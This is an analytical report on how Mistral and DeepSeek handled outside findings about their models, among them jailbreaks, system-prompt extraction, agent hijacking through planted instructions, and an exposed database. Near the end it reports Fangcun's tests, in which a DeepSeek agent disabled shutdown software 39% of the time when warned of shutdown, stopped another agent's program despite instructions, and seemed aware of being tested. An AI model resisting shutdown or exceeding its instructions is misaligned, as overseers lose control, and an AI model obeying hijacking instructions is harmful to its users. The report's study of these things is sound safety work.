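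Mistral reported systematic internal red teaming and automated tests of whether its text and multimodal models would produce child sexual exploitation material. The automated tests used its own data and data from outside suppliers. The company had a process for making sure that faults found in testing before release were fixed, either in the model or in another layer of protection. It released new models to about 5% of users first. It acknowledged that it had not yet adopted comprehensive red teaming by outsiders.

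The table compares Mistral's answers with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which made Enkrypt's two comparison models.

| Practice reported to Thorn | Mistral | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming for child safety by outside experts | Not comprehensively | Yes | Red teaming, but no mention of outsiders |
| Screening of what users submit | Yes, with its own tools | Yes | Yes, partly with Thorn's tools |
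| Screening of what the model produces | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Child-safety section in model cards | Not yet | Yes | Not mentioned |

The third row may matter most for Enkrypt's result. A filter on requests has to recognise harmful requests that jailbreaks are designed to disguise. Filtering answers is easier, because harmful text is harmful whatever prompt produced it. Mistral's cloud service filtered requests but not answers. A filter on answers there could have covered every user of its hosted models at once.

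Mistral also told Thorn that it had assessed 100% of its newly hosted models for their ability to produce child sexual exploitation material before making them available. Mistral numbers its versions by year and month, so Pixtral-Large (25.02) should date from February 2025 and fall within the reporting period. If the figure is right, Mistral tested the model before release, and a few months later Enkrypt still got unsafe answers to roughly half of its child-safety prompts. Mistral may have used easier prompts, or it may have found the weakness and either judged it tolerable or tried a fix that didn't work. The figure may also be wrong, since nobody outside the company checked it.

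Whichever of these is true, Mistral's problem in May 2025 was probably the quality of its testing. Google, which had a larger testing effort, told Thorn that it had built more than 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety and used such testing to evaluate over 700,000 model responses in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair because Google has far more money and many more products, but Mistral gave no count of its own prompts.

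Some of Mistral's other figures are hard to interpret and are weak evidence of safety. It reported that it had detected no known abuse images among user uploads, received no user reports and made no reports to the American clearing house for such material, whereas Anthropic detected and reported 859 uploads. Mistral may have had fewer users who tried to upload such images. But it had also stopped using Thorn's service for matching uploads against a list of known abuse images, and it declined to disclose how well its own detection tools performed. It could not say how many text prompts had sought exploitative material because it was still auditing its text content.

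Thorn made few criticisms. Portnoff and Simpson saw no gap between Mistral's stress testing and its promise, which required structured and regular testing but did not require outsiders to do it. They listed as unfinished work the missing screening of answers, the missing section in model cards, and a retrospective check of hosted models that Mistral had not yet assessed. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention*, the page on which the company set out its promises, reads "insert Thorn resource here" where a link to Thorn's summary should go.

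Mistral's earlier safety work makes it harder to credit Enkrypt with anything Mistral did next. Before the study, Mistral was already running child-safety tests and had named more red teaming as a priority for 2025, which it linked to the coming requirements of the EU's AI Act. If Mistral later tested more, Enkrypt would be one possible cause among several. If Mistral started screening the model's answers, that would be better evidence of Enkrypt's influence, because Mistral had promised to do so in 2024 and still had not when Enkrypt published.

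### What changed after May 2025

The clearest later change is to Mistral's filter, the external risk control that it offers to businesses using its models. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) introduced the filter in November 2024 and described system-level guardrails as critical. The same filter protected Mistral's own chatbot, Le Chat, and businesses could choose to add it to their products. It sorted text into nine categories, including sexual content. Mistral therefore already had a text filter when Enkrypt ran its tests, but the weakness Enkrypt reported was in prompts that combined text with images.

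Mistral has since replaced that version. The documentation page for the old filter, *Mistral Moderation 2411*, directs users to a successor numbered 2603, which suggests a March 2026 release. The successor has updated categories called Dangerous, Criminal and Jailbreaking. Nothing in the documentation links it to Enkrypt's report, though a filter that looks for jailbreaks is a sensible answer to a study made up of them. The successor came about ten months after the report, and by 2026 every large developer knew that people jailbreak models.

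Mistral would have to publish test results to show that the new filter blocks more harmful requests than the old one. It would also have to test the models without the filter, as DeepSeek did with R1, to show that the models themselves had improved.

Mistral's public documents are a poor guide to how much testing it does. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* assessed what the company had disclosed about a later model, Mistral Medium 3. It gave no credit on any of the 20 training-data indicators and noted that Mistral has a stated policy against discussing its datasets. Yet Mistral had told Thorn that it screened all of its training data, removing nudity from images and excluding certain websites. (Thorn pointed out that a nudity filter can miss exploitative images in which the child is clothed.) Mistral evidently shares some information with partners that ask about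 a specific danger but leaves it out of its public documents.

There is less evidence of how Mistral responded to the weapons half of Enkrypt's study. Thorn's reports deal only with children, so they could not have shown any change in how the models handle weapons prompts. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral published no dangerous capability tests for Large 3, its newer flagship. A year after Enkrypt announced that two Mistral models answered nine in ten prompts about weapons, Mistral had therefore given the public no way of knowing whether Large 3 could help someone build a weapon.

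It is unclear whether Mistral retrained either Pixtral model, or whether its documents for later models, up to Mistral Large 4, contain the kind of safety results that Enkrypt's findings warranted. Repeating the Pixtral tests on the newer models would show whether the weakness had gone, even if Mistral published nothing. Thorn's next annual report, which should cover the year that began just before Enkrypt's study, may show whether its talks with Mistral led to any red teaming.

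## How DeepSeek answered security researchers and the US government

Mistral answered Enkrypt with a statement, but there is no public evidence of a repair. In early 2025, DeepSeek instead fixed two faults in its online service soon after security companies reported them privately, and it seems to have made no public comment on either. In the same week, other researchers showed that a jailbreak could get its R1 model to help with almost any harmful request. DeepSeek does not appear to have replied, and the models it released over the following months still had the weakness when the US government tested them.

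### The open database and the leaked instructions

Wiz, a New York cloud security company, began looking for weak points in DeepSeek's systems when R1 became famous. It found about 30 DeepSeek web addresses open to the internet, most of them harmless, but two led to a database that required no password. The database held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January 2025, including users' conversations with the chatbot and secret keys for DeepSeek's service. A stranger could have taken full control of the database and perhaps copied passwords and files from the server. Wiz said it had only looked at what the database contained.

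Wiz told DeepSeek before it published anything. It did not know whom to contact, because DeepSeek reportedly had no public relations staff. According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. DeepSeek did not reply, but it closed the database within half an hour. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, was quoted in Deccan Herald as saying it took less than an hour, and CyberScoop wrote only that DeepSeek acted within hours. These accounts probably all go back to Wiz, and the differences between them hardly matter, since DeepSeek acted about as fast as a company can.

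Closing the database could not recover any data already copied, and Luttwak thought the fault was so easy to find that others had probably found it before Wiz. Wiz did not report whether DeepSeek had replaced the exposed keys or warned its users. The fix also does not show that DeepSeek began ongoing internal testing for similar mistakes.

A few days later, on 1 February, the security company Wallarm announced that it had got DeepSeek's chatbot to reveal its full system prompt, or standing instructions. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Security* reported Wallarm's statement that it had notified DeepSeek and that a fix was in place, but did not say how long the fix took. Wallarm kept its method secret, so outsiders could not easily check whether the fix worked. It did publish the whole prompt, so a fix could only make later versions harder to extract.

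Wallarm's finding is more relevant to model testing than the open database. Its researchers had to get around the model's refusal to disclose its instructions, so they found a jailbreak as well as a leak. If Wallarm was testing R1, which was less than two weeks old, DeepSeek had very little time to retrain it and check the result. DeepSeek more likely added a filter or changed the instructions instead.

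DeepSeek spoke publicly that week about another problem. *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company had announced a "large-scale malicious attack" on its platform, which had forced it to pause new sign-ups. DeepSeek had a practical reason to explain the pause, because people were trying to register and couldn't.

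### Jailbreaks published without a reply

KELA, a company that tracks cybercrime, published its tests of R1 on 27 January, two days before the news about the database. Meyer (2025), in *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, reported that KELA's researchers had jailbroken the model in a wide range of scenarios. R1 produced ransomware, gave instructions for making explosives and toxins, and made up personal information. One of the jailbreaks was an old one that OpenAI had already blocked in its recent models.

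KELA also objected that R1 shows users its reasoning, whereas OpenAI's o1-preview hid it. KELA argued that the visible reasoning could contain harmful material, such as pieces of malicious code, and could help an attacker guess which prompts would get past the refusals. To fix this, DeepSeek would have had to hide the reasoning or train the model to reason more safely. Meyer gave no success rate for KELA's attacks, so they show that R1 could fail badly but not how often.

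On 31 January, Cisco reported that a program had automatically found ways around R1's refusals for all 50 requests it tested. Cisco's researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania had drawn the requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. People helped to verify the results, and the assessment cost less than $50.

Dyos described the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts, which is slightly misleading. The requests were harmful questions, and the program searched for a jailbreak to go with each. The 100% rate therefore means that an inexpensive automated search found a jailbreak for every question, not that R1 answered every harmful question it was asked.

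R1 did worst of the models that Cisco compared, but by a small margin. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 13 of the 50 requests, or 26%. The remaining models ranged from 36% to 96%, according to SecurityWeek. The model at 96% complied with 48 requests and R1 with all 50, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers who commented on Cisco's post noticed from its chart that Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o had done little better than R1. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is much less likely to be chance, and it shows that a reasoning model could do a good deal better than R1.

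Cisco went further and suggested, without testing the idea, that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised the model's safety. One reader objected that DeepSeek might simply have spent little effort on refusals. In that case some further training might have been enough to fix the problem, whereas DeepSeek would have had to give up part of what made R1 cheap if the training methods were to blame. Cisco also had a product to sell. Its method resembled the one in its own AI security service, and it advised businesses to buy protection from third parties.

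DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Dyos asked about the results, and Meyer reported no reply to KELA. DeepSeek does not appear to have publicly answered Cisco or KELA since. The closest thing to an answer is the jailbreak testing in the R1 paper that September. Cisco did not mention telling DeepSeek about its results before publishing them.

DeepSeek's silence in the press may not mean that it ignored researchers' findings, because researchers can also report jailbreaks through the channels they use for software bugs. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, has a record of one jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek's service as well as on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. DeepSeek may have dealt with such reports without any journalist asking about them.

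### The US government's evaluation

The US government published its results on 30 September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, the upgraded R1-0528 from May, and the later V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance rather than security or political bias.

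With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so V3.1 did no better, even though DeepSeek had had longer to work on it. These results are the best available evidence on whether DeepSeek acted on the January findings, and they show that a widely known kind of attack still worked on its most secure model nearly every time. Cisco used a different method, so the difference between its 100% and CAISI's 94% isn't evidence of a small improvement.

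CAISI also tested DeepSeek's models in agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email. NIST defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an agent asked to summarise the day's messages might read one that contains an order to forward the user's passwords. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

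The ratio means little without the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, a ratio of about nine. The 37% rate is alarming in itself, because a business that let such an agent read its email would be taking a serious risk however other models performed.

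Ticong reported that CAISI had run the models from local copies instead of through their developers' services. This can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the others. As in Enkrypt's study, the hosted American models may have benefited from filters. DeepSeek's models ran without any, so the test may understate the protection on DeepSeek's own service.

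However, the missing filters can't account for most of the gap. If the 8% is a plain average of the four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. OpenAI had released that model's weights too, so an open-weight developer could evidently do much better than 94%.

CAISI tested the downloadable models, so DeepSeek could not have improved its result by changing its own service. It would have had to release a better model. By the time the results came out, it had already released V3.2, which Tom's Hardware pointed out CAISI had not tested.

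DeepSeek does not appear to have replied. NIST did not mention any contact with the company before or after the tests. In a statement released with the announcement, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick presented the work as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In one set of questions, according to Ticong, V3.1 did this in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

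On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Lutnick counted DeepSeek's weakness in cyber tasks as a failing. For anyone worried about misuse, the lower score is good news, because a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to a criminal. CAISI had in effect run a dangerous capability test on a DeepSeek model, of a kind that DeepSeek itself had not published, and Lutnick announced the result as a measure of who was ahead.

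### Why DeepSeek repaired some faults and not others

The table sets out the five findings. DeepSeek does not appear to have commented publicly on any of them.

| Finding | Did the finder report telling DeepSeek first? | Who was most directly at risk | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open database (Wiz) | Yes | DeepSeek and its users | Within hours at most |
| Leaked system prompt (Wallarm) | Yes | DeepSeek | Yes, by Wallarm's account |
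| Jailbreaks of R1 (KELA) | Not in the press account | Other people | None known |
| Jailbreaks of R1 (Cisco) | No | Other people | None known |
| Jailbreaks and agent hijacking (CAISI) | No | Other people, and users of agents | None known |

The pattern fits the idea that DeepSeek responds to private reports and ignores publicity. Private reports usually contain the details a company needs to fix a problem, such as the address of an open database. Cisco published scores and categories of harm but did not provide the sample answers and procedure that its readers asked for. DeepSeek could still have looked for the problem without them, because HarmBench is public and a similar test would have cost it very little.

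Researchers also tend to report a fault privately if it is easy to fix. FAR.AI, for instance, explained in *Security Stress Test* that it tells developers about faults they can patch and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. If other researchers do the same, developers will appear to respond well to private reports even if the privacy makes no difference. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of private notice from the effect of an easy fix. Wallarm's case comes closest, because DeepSeek reportedly fixed a jailbreak after private notice, but the fix probably did not involve the model's training.

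The amount of work each repair required better explains what happened in January and February. An engineer can close a database in minutes. To make a model refuse more reliably, the developer has to train it further, check that it hasn't become worse at maths or started refusing harmless questions, and release the new version. Even then, the old copies stay in circulation. Nobody could reasonably have expected DeepSeek to do all that in the week after KELA and Cisco published.

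This explanation weakens with time. DeepSeek upgraded R1 in May, about four months after the jailbreak reports, and then released V3.1, so it had at least two chances to improve refusals. It could also have added filters to its own service at any time without retraining a model. The old jailbreak that FAR.AI used on V4-Pro in 2026 worked through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have blocked that known text with very little effort.

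A Chinese company that releases its weights can apparently make its models more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking. In its 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model potentially more resistant to both than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, though GLM-5.2 still blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. DeepSeek could reply that better refusals are hardly worth the trouble in an open-weight model because users can get around them, a point CAISI acknowledged in the same assessment.

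DeepSeek may have been less motivated to fix jailbreaks than to secure its open database. The database exposed its own systems to strangers, whereas a jailbreak mostly endangers the victims of whoever uses it. Customers may not have been complaining, either. Several readers of Cisco's post saw the lack of refusals as an advantage. Agent hijacking, by contrast, harms the customer whose agent leaks the passwords. If self-interest explains DeepSeek's choices, its later models should become harder to hijack before they become harder to jailbreak. CAISI tested V4 in 2026, so DeepSeek had some reason to expect that outsiders would check.

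The politics of the American results probably matter less than they first appear to, but they help explain why DeepSeek didn't answer CAISI. Admitting the problems would have supported Lutnick's case against Chinese AI, and denying them would have drawn more attention to the figures. DeepSeek also couldn't fix some of the problems, because Chinese rules control what its models may say about politics. The security findings were easier to dismiss because they were announced alongside a complaint about Communist Party narratives.

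The US government was also mainly addressing DeepSeek's potential users, not the company. In June 2026, the *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office said work on DeepSeek's models was meant to help researchers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, but DeepSeek had little to gain from working with it. The US Navy had told its staff back in January not to use DeepSeek's app "in any capacity", as Silicon UK reported, and a better jailbreak score was unlikely to win the company American government customers. DeepSeek had more to gain from answering *Nature*'s referees, because it wanted to publish in the journal.

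A warning to buyers can still put pressure on a developer if the buyers leave, but there was little sign of that by September 2025. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, despite months of bad publicity about their security. The publicity may have slowed the rise, but DeepSeek would not have seen that in its figures.

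Politics cannot explain why DeepSeek also ignored KELA and Cisco, which are private companies, or why it never replied to Wiz, which had helped it by reporting a problem with its database. DeepSeek rarely answers anyone, and it acted on Wiz's report without replying, so its silence about CAISI is weak evidence that it rejected the findings. Its repairs are better evidence. They suggest that its response depended more on how easy a problem was to fix and how much risk it posed to DeepSeek itself than on how the finding reached the company.

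### Repairs by other companies

Since R1's weights are public, other companies can retrain the model without waiting for DeepSeek. The Chinese technology company Huawei and Zhejiang University did so in 2025 and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Ticong relayed Huawei's claims that it blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better, but cited no figures or independent tests. It is also unclear what Huawei counts as a common threat. If the term includes forbidden political content, the model could score well mostly by avoiding politics. The jailbreak claim is more relevant to the weakness that KELA and Cisco found, but to confirm it, outsiders would need to repeat Cisco's kind of search on the new version.

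Other companies can also protect R1 without retraining it by putting filters around it. Cisco recommended this, and DeepSeek gave developers much the same advice in the R1 paper. A reader commenting on Cisco's post noted that Nvidia and Amazon were already offering R1 on their own platforms. A business that uses a filtered or retrained version may get a reasonably safe product even if DeepSeek does nothing.

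DeepSeek-R1-Safe, Huawei's version of R1, probably reduces the pressure on DeepSeek, because the careful businesses most likely to demand a safer model can now get one elsewhere. It does much less to prevent misuse. Someone who wants instructions for a poison can still download the original R1, so Huawei's version mainly protects people who were not trying to do harm. It should not weaken criticism of DeepSeek for releasing a model that helps criminals.

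Huawei's version also cannot explain DeepSeek's earlier inaction. Ticong wrote about it in early October 2025, eight months after the jailbreak reports and after DeepSeek had released R1-0528 and V3.1 with the same weakness. If it influenced DeepSeek at all, it would have affected only later models. A safer R1 also does not protect people who download V3.1 or V3.2. Huawei or somebody else would have to repeat the work for each new release, whereas DeepSeek could improve a model's refusals once, before release, and every copy would include the improvement.

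## What DeepSeek tested, published and fixed in later releases

Referees at *Nature* helped get safety tests of R1 published in September 2025. For about a year afterward, DeepSeek's own documents included no similar tests of its next models. In late November 2026, Concordia AI published a DeepSeek-funded assessment of one V4 model, and a week later DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on severe risks.

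### DeepSeek's documents after R1

| Release | Date | DeepSeek's document | Safety tests in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Technical report | None |
| V4 preview (Pro and Flash) | 24 April 2026 | Model card | None |
| V4 preview (Pro and Flash) | 24 April 2026 | Technical report | None in the chapters on training and evaluation |
| V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | No separate report known | None known |
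| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | Technical report | No safety section in the contents |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Release announcement | None in the press account |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on V3.2, evaluates the model on 19 benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding, web search and the use of software tools, none of which measures refusals. It cites the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, in which DeepSeek had published safety tests a few months earlier. DeepSeek acknowledged three limitations: V3.2 knew less about the world than the best closed models, needed longer answers to match their quality, and did worse on complex tasks. It did not mention jailbreaks, although the US government had published its results on DeepSeek's earlier models in September.

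DeepSeek wrote in the report that it had merged reasoning, agent and "human alignment" training into one stage of reinforcement learning. Human alignment training usually teaches a model to behave as people want, which normally includes refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale only on reasoning data to improve its maths and coding. If the alignment data taught V3.2 to refuse, Speciale probably had less of that training, so it would have been informative to test how often each version refuses harmful requests. The report compares them only on reasoning, maths and coding.

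DeepSeek (2026) published an eight-page model card for V4, dated 27 April. It covers the architecture, the size of the two models (Pro and the smaller Flash), the licence, the intended uses and the sources of training data. It reports no safety tests, and the only tests it mentions are checks of the training data, in a passage about removing personal information. DeepSeek described V4 as a general-purpose model for everyday uses such as answering questions and general agent tasks. Customers of its online service must accept its terms of use, while people who download the weights get them under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how they use the model.

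The V4 technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is much longer but has no section on safety, and its chapters on training and evaluation contain no safety tests. In the closing chapter, DeepSeek wrote about minimising the risk that a bold new architecture would fail in training.

DeepSeek did extensive testing of other kinds. For coding, it collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 of its own engineers and kept 30 after checking their quality. For office work, it wrote 30 professional tasks spanning 13 industries and had people blindly compare V4's answers with a rival model's. It also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes. DeepSeek said it designed these evaluations around the main uses of its chatbot and its service for developers. Given the effort it put into these tests, DeepSeek could easily have also tested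 V4 on the 1,120 safety questions from the R1 paper, and it may have done so without publishing the results.

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is mainly about shrinking the KV cache, the model's working memory of text it has already read. Its table of contents lists evaluations of reasoning, agents and teams of agents, but none of safety. DeepSeek had more reason to include safety evaluations than it did for V4, which handled only text. V4.1-Flash also accepts images, and Enkrypt had got unsafe answers out of Mistral's Pixtral models with prompts that combined text and images. DeepSeek also wrote that V4.1-Flash could complete more than 95% of real-world tasks, which, if true, would make it more useful to criminals as well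 as to everyone else.

The October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, followed the same pattern. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reported DeepSeek's claims about speed, price and coding scores, but no safety claims. At the same time, DeepSeek began selling developers a service that searches the web and fetches pages. Agents that read web pages can be hijacked, and CAISI had found a year earlier that DeepSeek's models were especially vulnerable to this.

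These documents show only that DeepSeek stopped publishing safety tests after R1, not whether it stopped running them. Technical reports are mostly for engineers, and a paper on memory compression has little reason to discuss nerve agents. The first version of the R1 paper had no safety results either. DeepSeek added them for a journal, and it posted the later reports online without peer review. The lack of safety results in the V4 model card is more telling, because a model card is a more natural place for them.

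### What Stanford's assessment adds

Stanford CRFM finished assessing DeepSeek's disclosures in December 2025, the month of the V3.2 report. The assessment suggests that peer review had a more lasting effect on what outsiders know about R1's training than on what they know about its risks. The assessors used the *Nature* paper's supplementary file as evidence. They gave DeepSeek credit for disclosing the source of its synthetic data (training text written by other models) and noted that the *Nature* paper had clarified which models produced it. DeepSeek still got no credit for publishing risk evaluations at R1's release.

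The credit was an exception, as DeepSeek scored zero on each of the first ten indicators, all of which concern training data. The assessors also found that someone had asked DeepSeek on GitHub for the name of its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and had received no reply. This was a routine engineering question, so DeepSeek's silence towards outsiders evidently extended beyond awkward findings about safety.

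The assessment also quotes an older disclosure in which DeepSeek said it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its training data. The V4 card repeats the neighbouring sentences on personal information almost word for word but leaves out the ones on harmful content. DeepSeek may have kept the filters and dropped the description because the card follows a form, much like the one EU law prescribes, that doesn't require one.

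### An old jailbreak that still worked

In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that a publicly known jailbreak for its predecessor, V3.2, still worked on V4-Pro.

The first half of this result is evidence of safety work at DeepSeek. A model that has learned only to predict text and follow instructions does not refuse every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, so DeepSeek must have trained V4-Pro to refuse such requests, filtered them in its online service, or both. It is hard to see how DeepSeek could have reached a perfect score without testing the model on at least some harmful questions, though it published none of this testing.

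The second half suggests that the testing did not lead to a fix for this weakness. Anyone could have found the jailbreak on social media, and checking whether it worked on a new model would have taken a few minutes. DeepSeek may not have checked. It may have found the weakness and released V4-Pro anyway, perhaps because better refusals do little to protect an open-weight model. Or it may have tried to fix the problem by training on examples of the jailbreak, and failed.

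DeepSeek's training methods may also explain why the weakness survived. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a process, after the initial training, that was largely the same as V3.2's. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models on subjects such as maths and coding, then taught a single model to imitate more than ten of them. Models that learn to refuse in similar ways, perhaps from similar examples, will probably fail in similar ways. To prevent this, DeepSeek would have had to add jailbreaks to the training.

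All of these explanations are consistent with DeepSeek having done internal testing. A company that tested only direct requests would have seen V4-Pro as a complete success, and Chinese content rules give DeepSeek a reason to test such requests. FAR.AI's result is therefore better evidence about the quality of DeepSeek's testing than about whether it tested at all. It is more likely that DeepSeek's tests were too easy than that it ran none, and the same is true of Mistral, which told Thorn that it had tested all its newly hosted models.

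The finding concerned the April preview. DeepSeek released the official V4 Pro in August, about three months later, so it had time to fix the weakness FAR.AI had publicly described. Running the same jailbreak on the August version and on V4.1 would show whether it did, and would take little work for anyone with access to the models.

### Why CAISI's 2026 evaluation cannot show improvement

The US government's CAISI tested the jailbreak resistance of three DeepSeek models in 2025 and also ran hijacking tests that year. It repeated neither in its evaluation of V4 Pro, so its results don't show whether V4 resists these attacks better than earlier models. The evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, one week after the preview came out, used nine benchmarks of cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and maths. It also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of an American model of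 similar ability.

CAISI's main conclusion was that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the best American models. To combine the nine benchmarks into one figure, it used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model's chance of solving a task rises with its ability and falls with the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. CAISI reported ability on a scale where every 200 points multiplies the odds of success by three. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

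CAISI's method cannot show whether a model has become safer, because it counts both refusals and failed attempts as unsolved tasks. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 to refuse hacking tasks, but if it had, the method would have recorded the change as a loss of ability.

V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks in CAISI's 2025 hacking benchmark, and V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% in 2026. CAISI used a different benchmark the second time, so the lower score doesn't mean that DeepSeek's models got worse at hacking. On the same 2026 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 32%. On this evidence, a criminal with V4 Pro would get about as much hacking help as one with the smaller OpenAI model, if both models complied. This comparison and FAR.AI's result roughly sum up what outsiders knew about V4's misuse risk in the spring of 2026, and neither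 came from DeepSeek.

CAISI found that V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, but more like a model from eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which were not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 look bad. A company's choice of tests can make its model look about six months more advanced, and the same caution applies to the safety questions that DeepSeek wrote for R1.

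### Chinese outsiders test V4.1

Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published the first broad comparison of safety across DeepSeek's V4 models. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, described 34 evaluations of whether V4.1-Flash-1017, working as an agent, would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek and used the same public service as any customer.

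Fangcun found that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. However, in one set of tests where the agent received a warning that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. The rate fell to 2% with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the agent stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

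The drop from 39% to 2% is encouraging for careful operators, who can add one sentence to the instructions. But operators who don't know about the problem won't add it. The other agent's program also stopped running despite an explicit instruction. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it might behave worse in ordinary use.

Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release this version until 17 October. Fangcun probably spent the first two weeks testing older versions, which it needed for the comparison, and had about nine days to test the new one. The Reuters story includes no scores for the older models, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

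If the improvement is real, it is the best sign that DeepSeek did safety work on its later models without publishing it. It could also be a by-product of better training in following instructions, because a model does better in several of the scenarios by doing what it is told. The improvement doesn't show whether DeepSeek fixed the jailbreak weakness that FAR.AI found, because in a jailbreak, following instructions is the problem.

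Fangcun had reasons both to find faults in the model and to describe them mildly, so its mixed results are easier to believe than uniformly good or bad ones would have been. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* mentions that the company is developing products. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argued that developers can't rely on training alone and need outside monitoring while their models run. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, avoided singling out DeepSeek and described the faults as common to the whole industry. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, emphasised that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

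### An assessment that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek's practice changed on 26 November 2026 with the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a safety evaluation it had commissioned from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety research and governance. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not edit or approve the findings. They agreed the fee beforehand, so it did not depend on the outcome.

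These terms are good because DeepSeek gave up control of the test questions, the grading and the decision about what to publish. It had controlled all three for the R1 paper, and the referees could only read the result. The commission also covered "systemic risk", meaning very severe harm, which the R1 tests did not. It was therefore a real change from the position that the Future of Life Institute had recorded in June.

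Concordia published its assessment about three and a half months after the August date in the model's name, too late for anyone to use it in deciding whether to release the model. By then, TechNode had reported that DeepSeek was sending requests for V4 Pro to V4.1-Flash, a newer model that could also read images, starting on 10 September. The assessment may still help people who run their own copies of V4 Pro.

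The choice of V4 Pro 0813 suggests that the two sides agreed on the work in August or early September, when that model was still the flagship. If DeepSeek had commissioned the work in October, in response to Fangcun's findings, it would more likely have chosen V4.1-Flash-1017, which Fangcun described as the most-used model on the developer platform OpenRouter in the week after its release. DeepSeek has not explained its reasons. It may have been influenced by FAR.AI's May report on an earlier version of the same model, by legal requirements, or by the general alarm about AI agents during the summer.

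### The December policy

On 3 December, a week after Concordia's report, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing systemic risks. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a short item in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, relayed the main points. DeepSeek described the policy as its internal framework for identifying, measuring and reducing four kinds of risk throughout a model's life: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It acknowledged that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced models may already have the potential to cause such harm.

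The list differs clearly from the risks DeepSeek had disclosed for R1, which were mostly ones like privacy, copyright and bias. Three of the four new risks call for dangerous capability tests, so if DeepSeek takes the list seriously, it will have to run tests of a kind it has never published. The list also closely matches the severe risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so European law may have influenced the policy more than any tester did.

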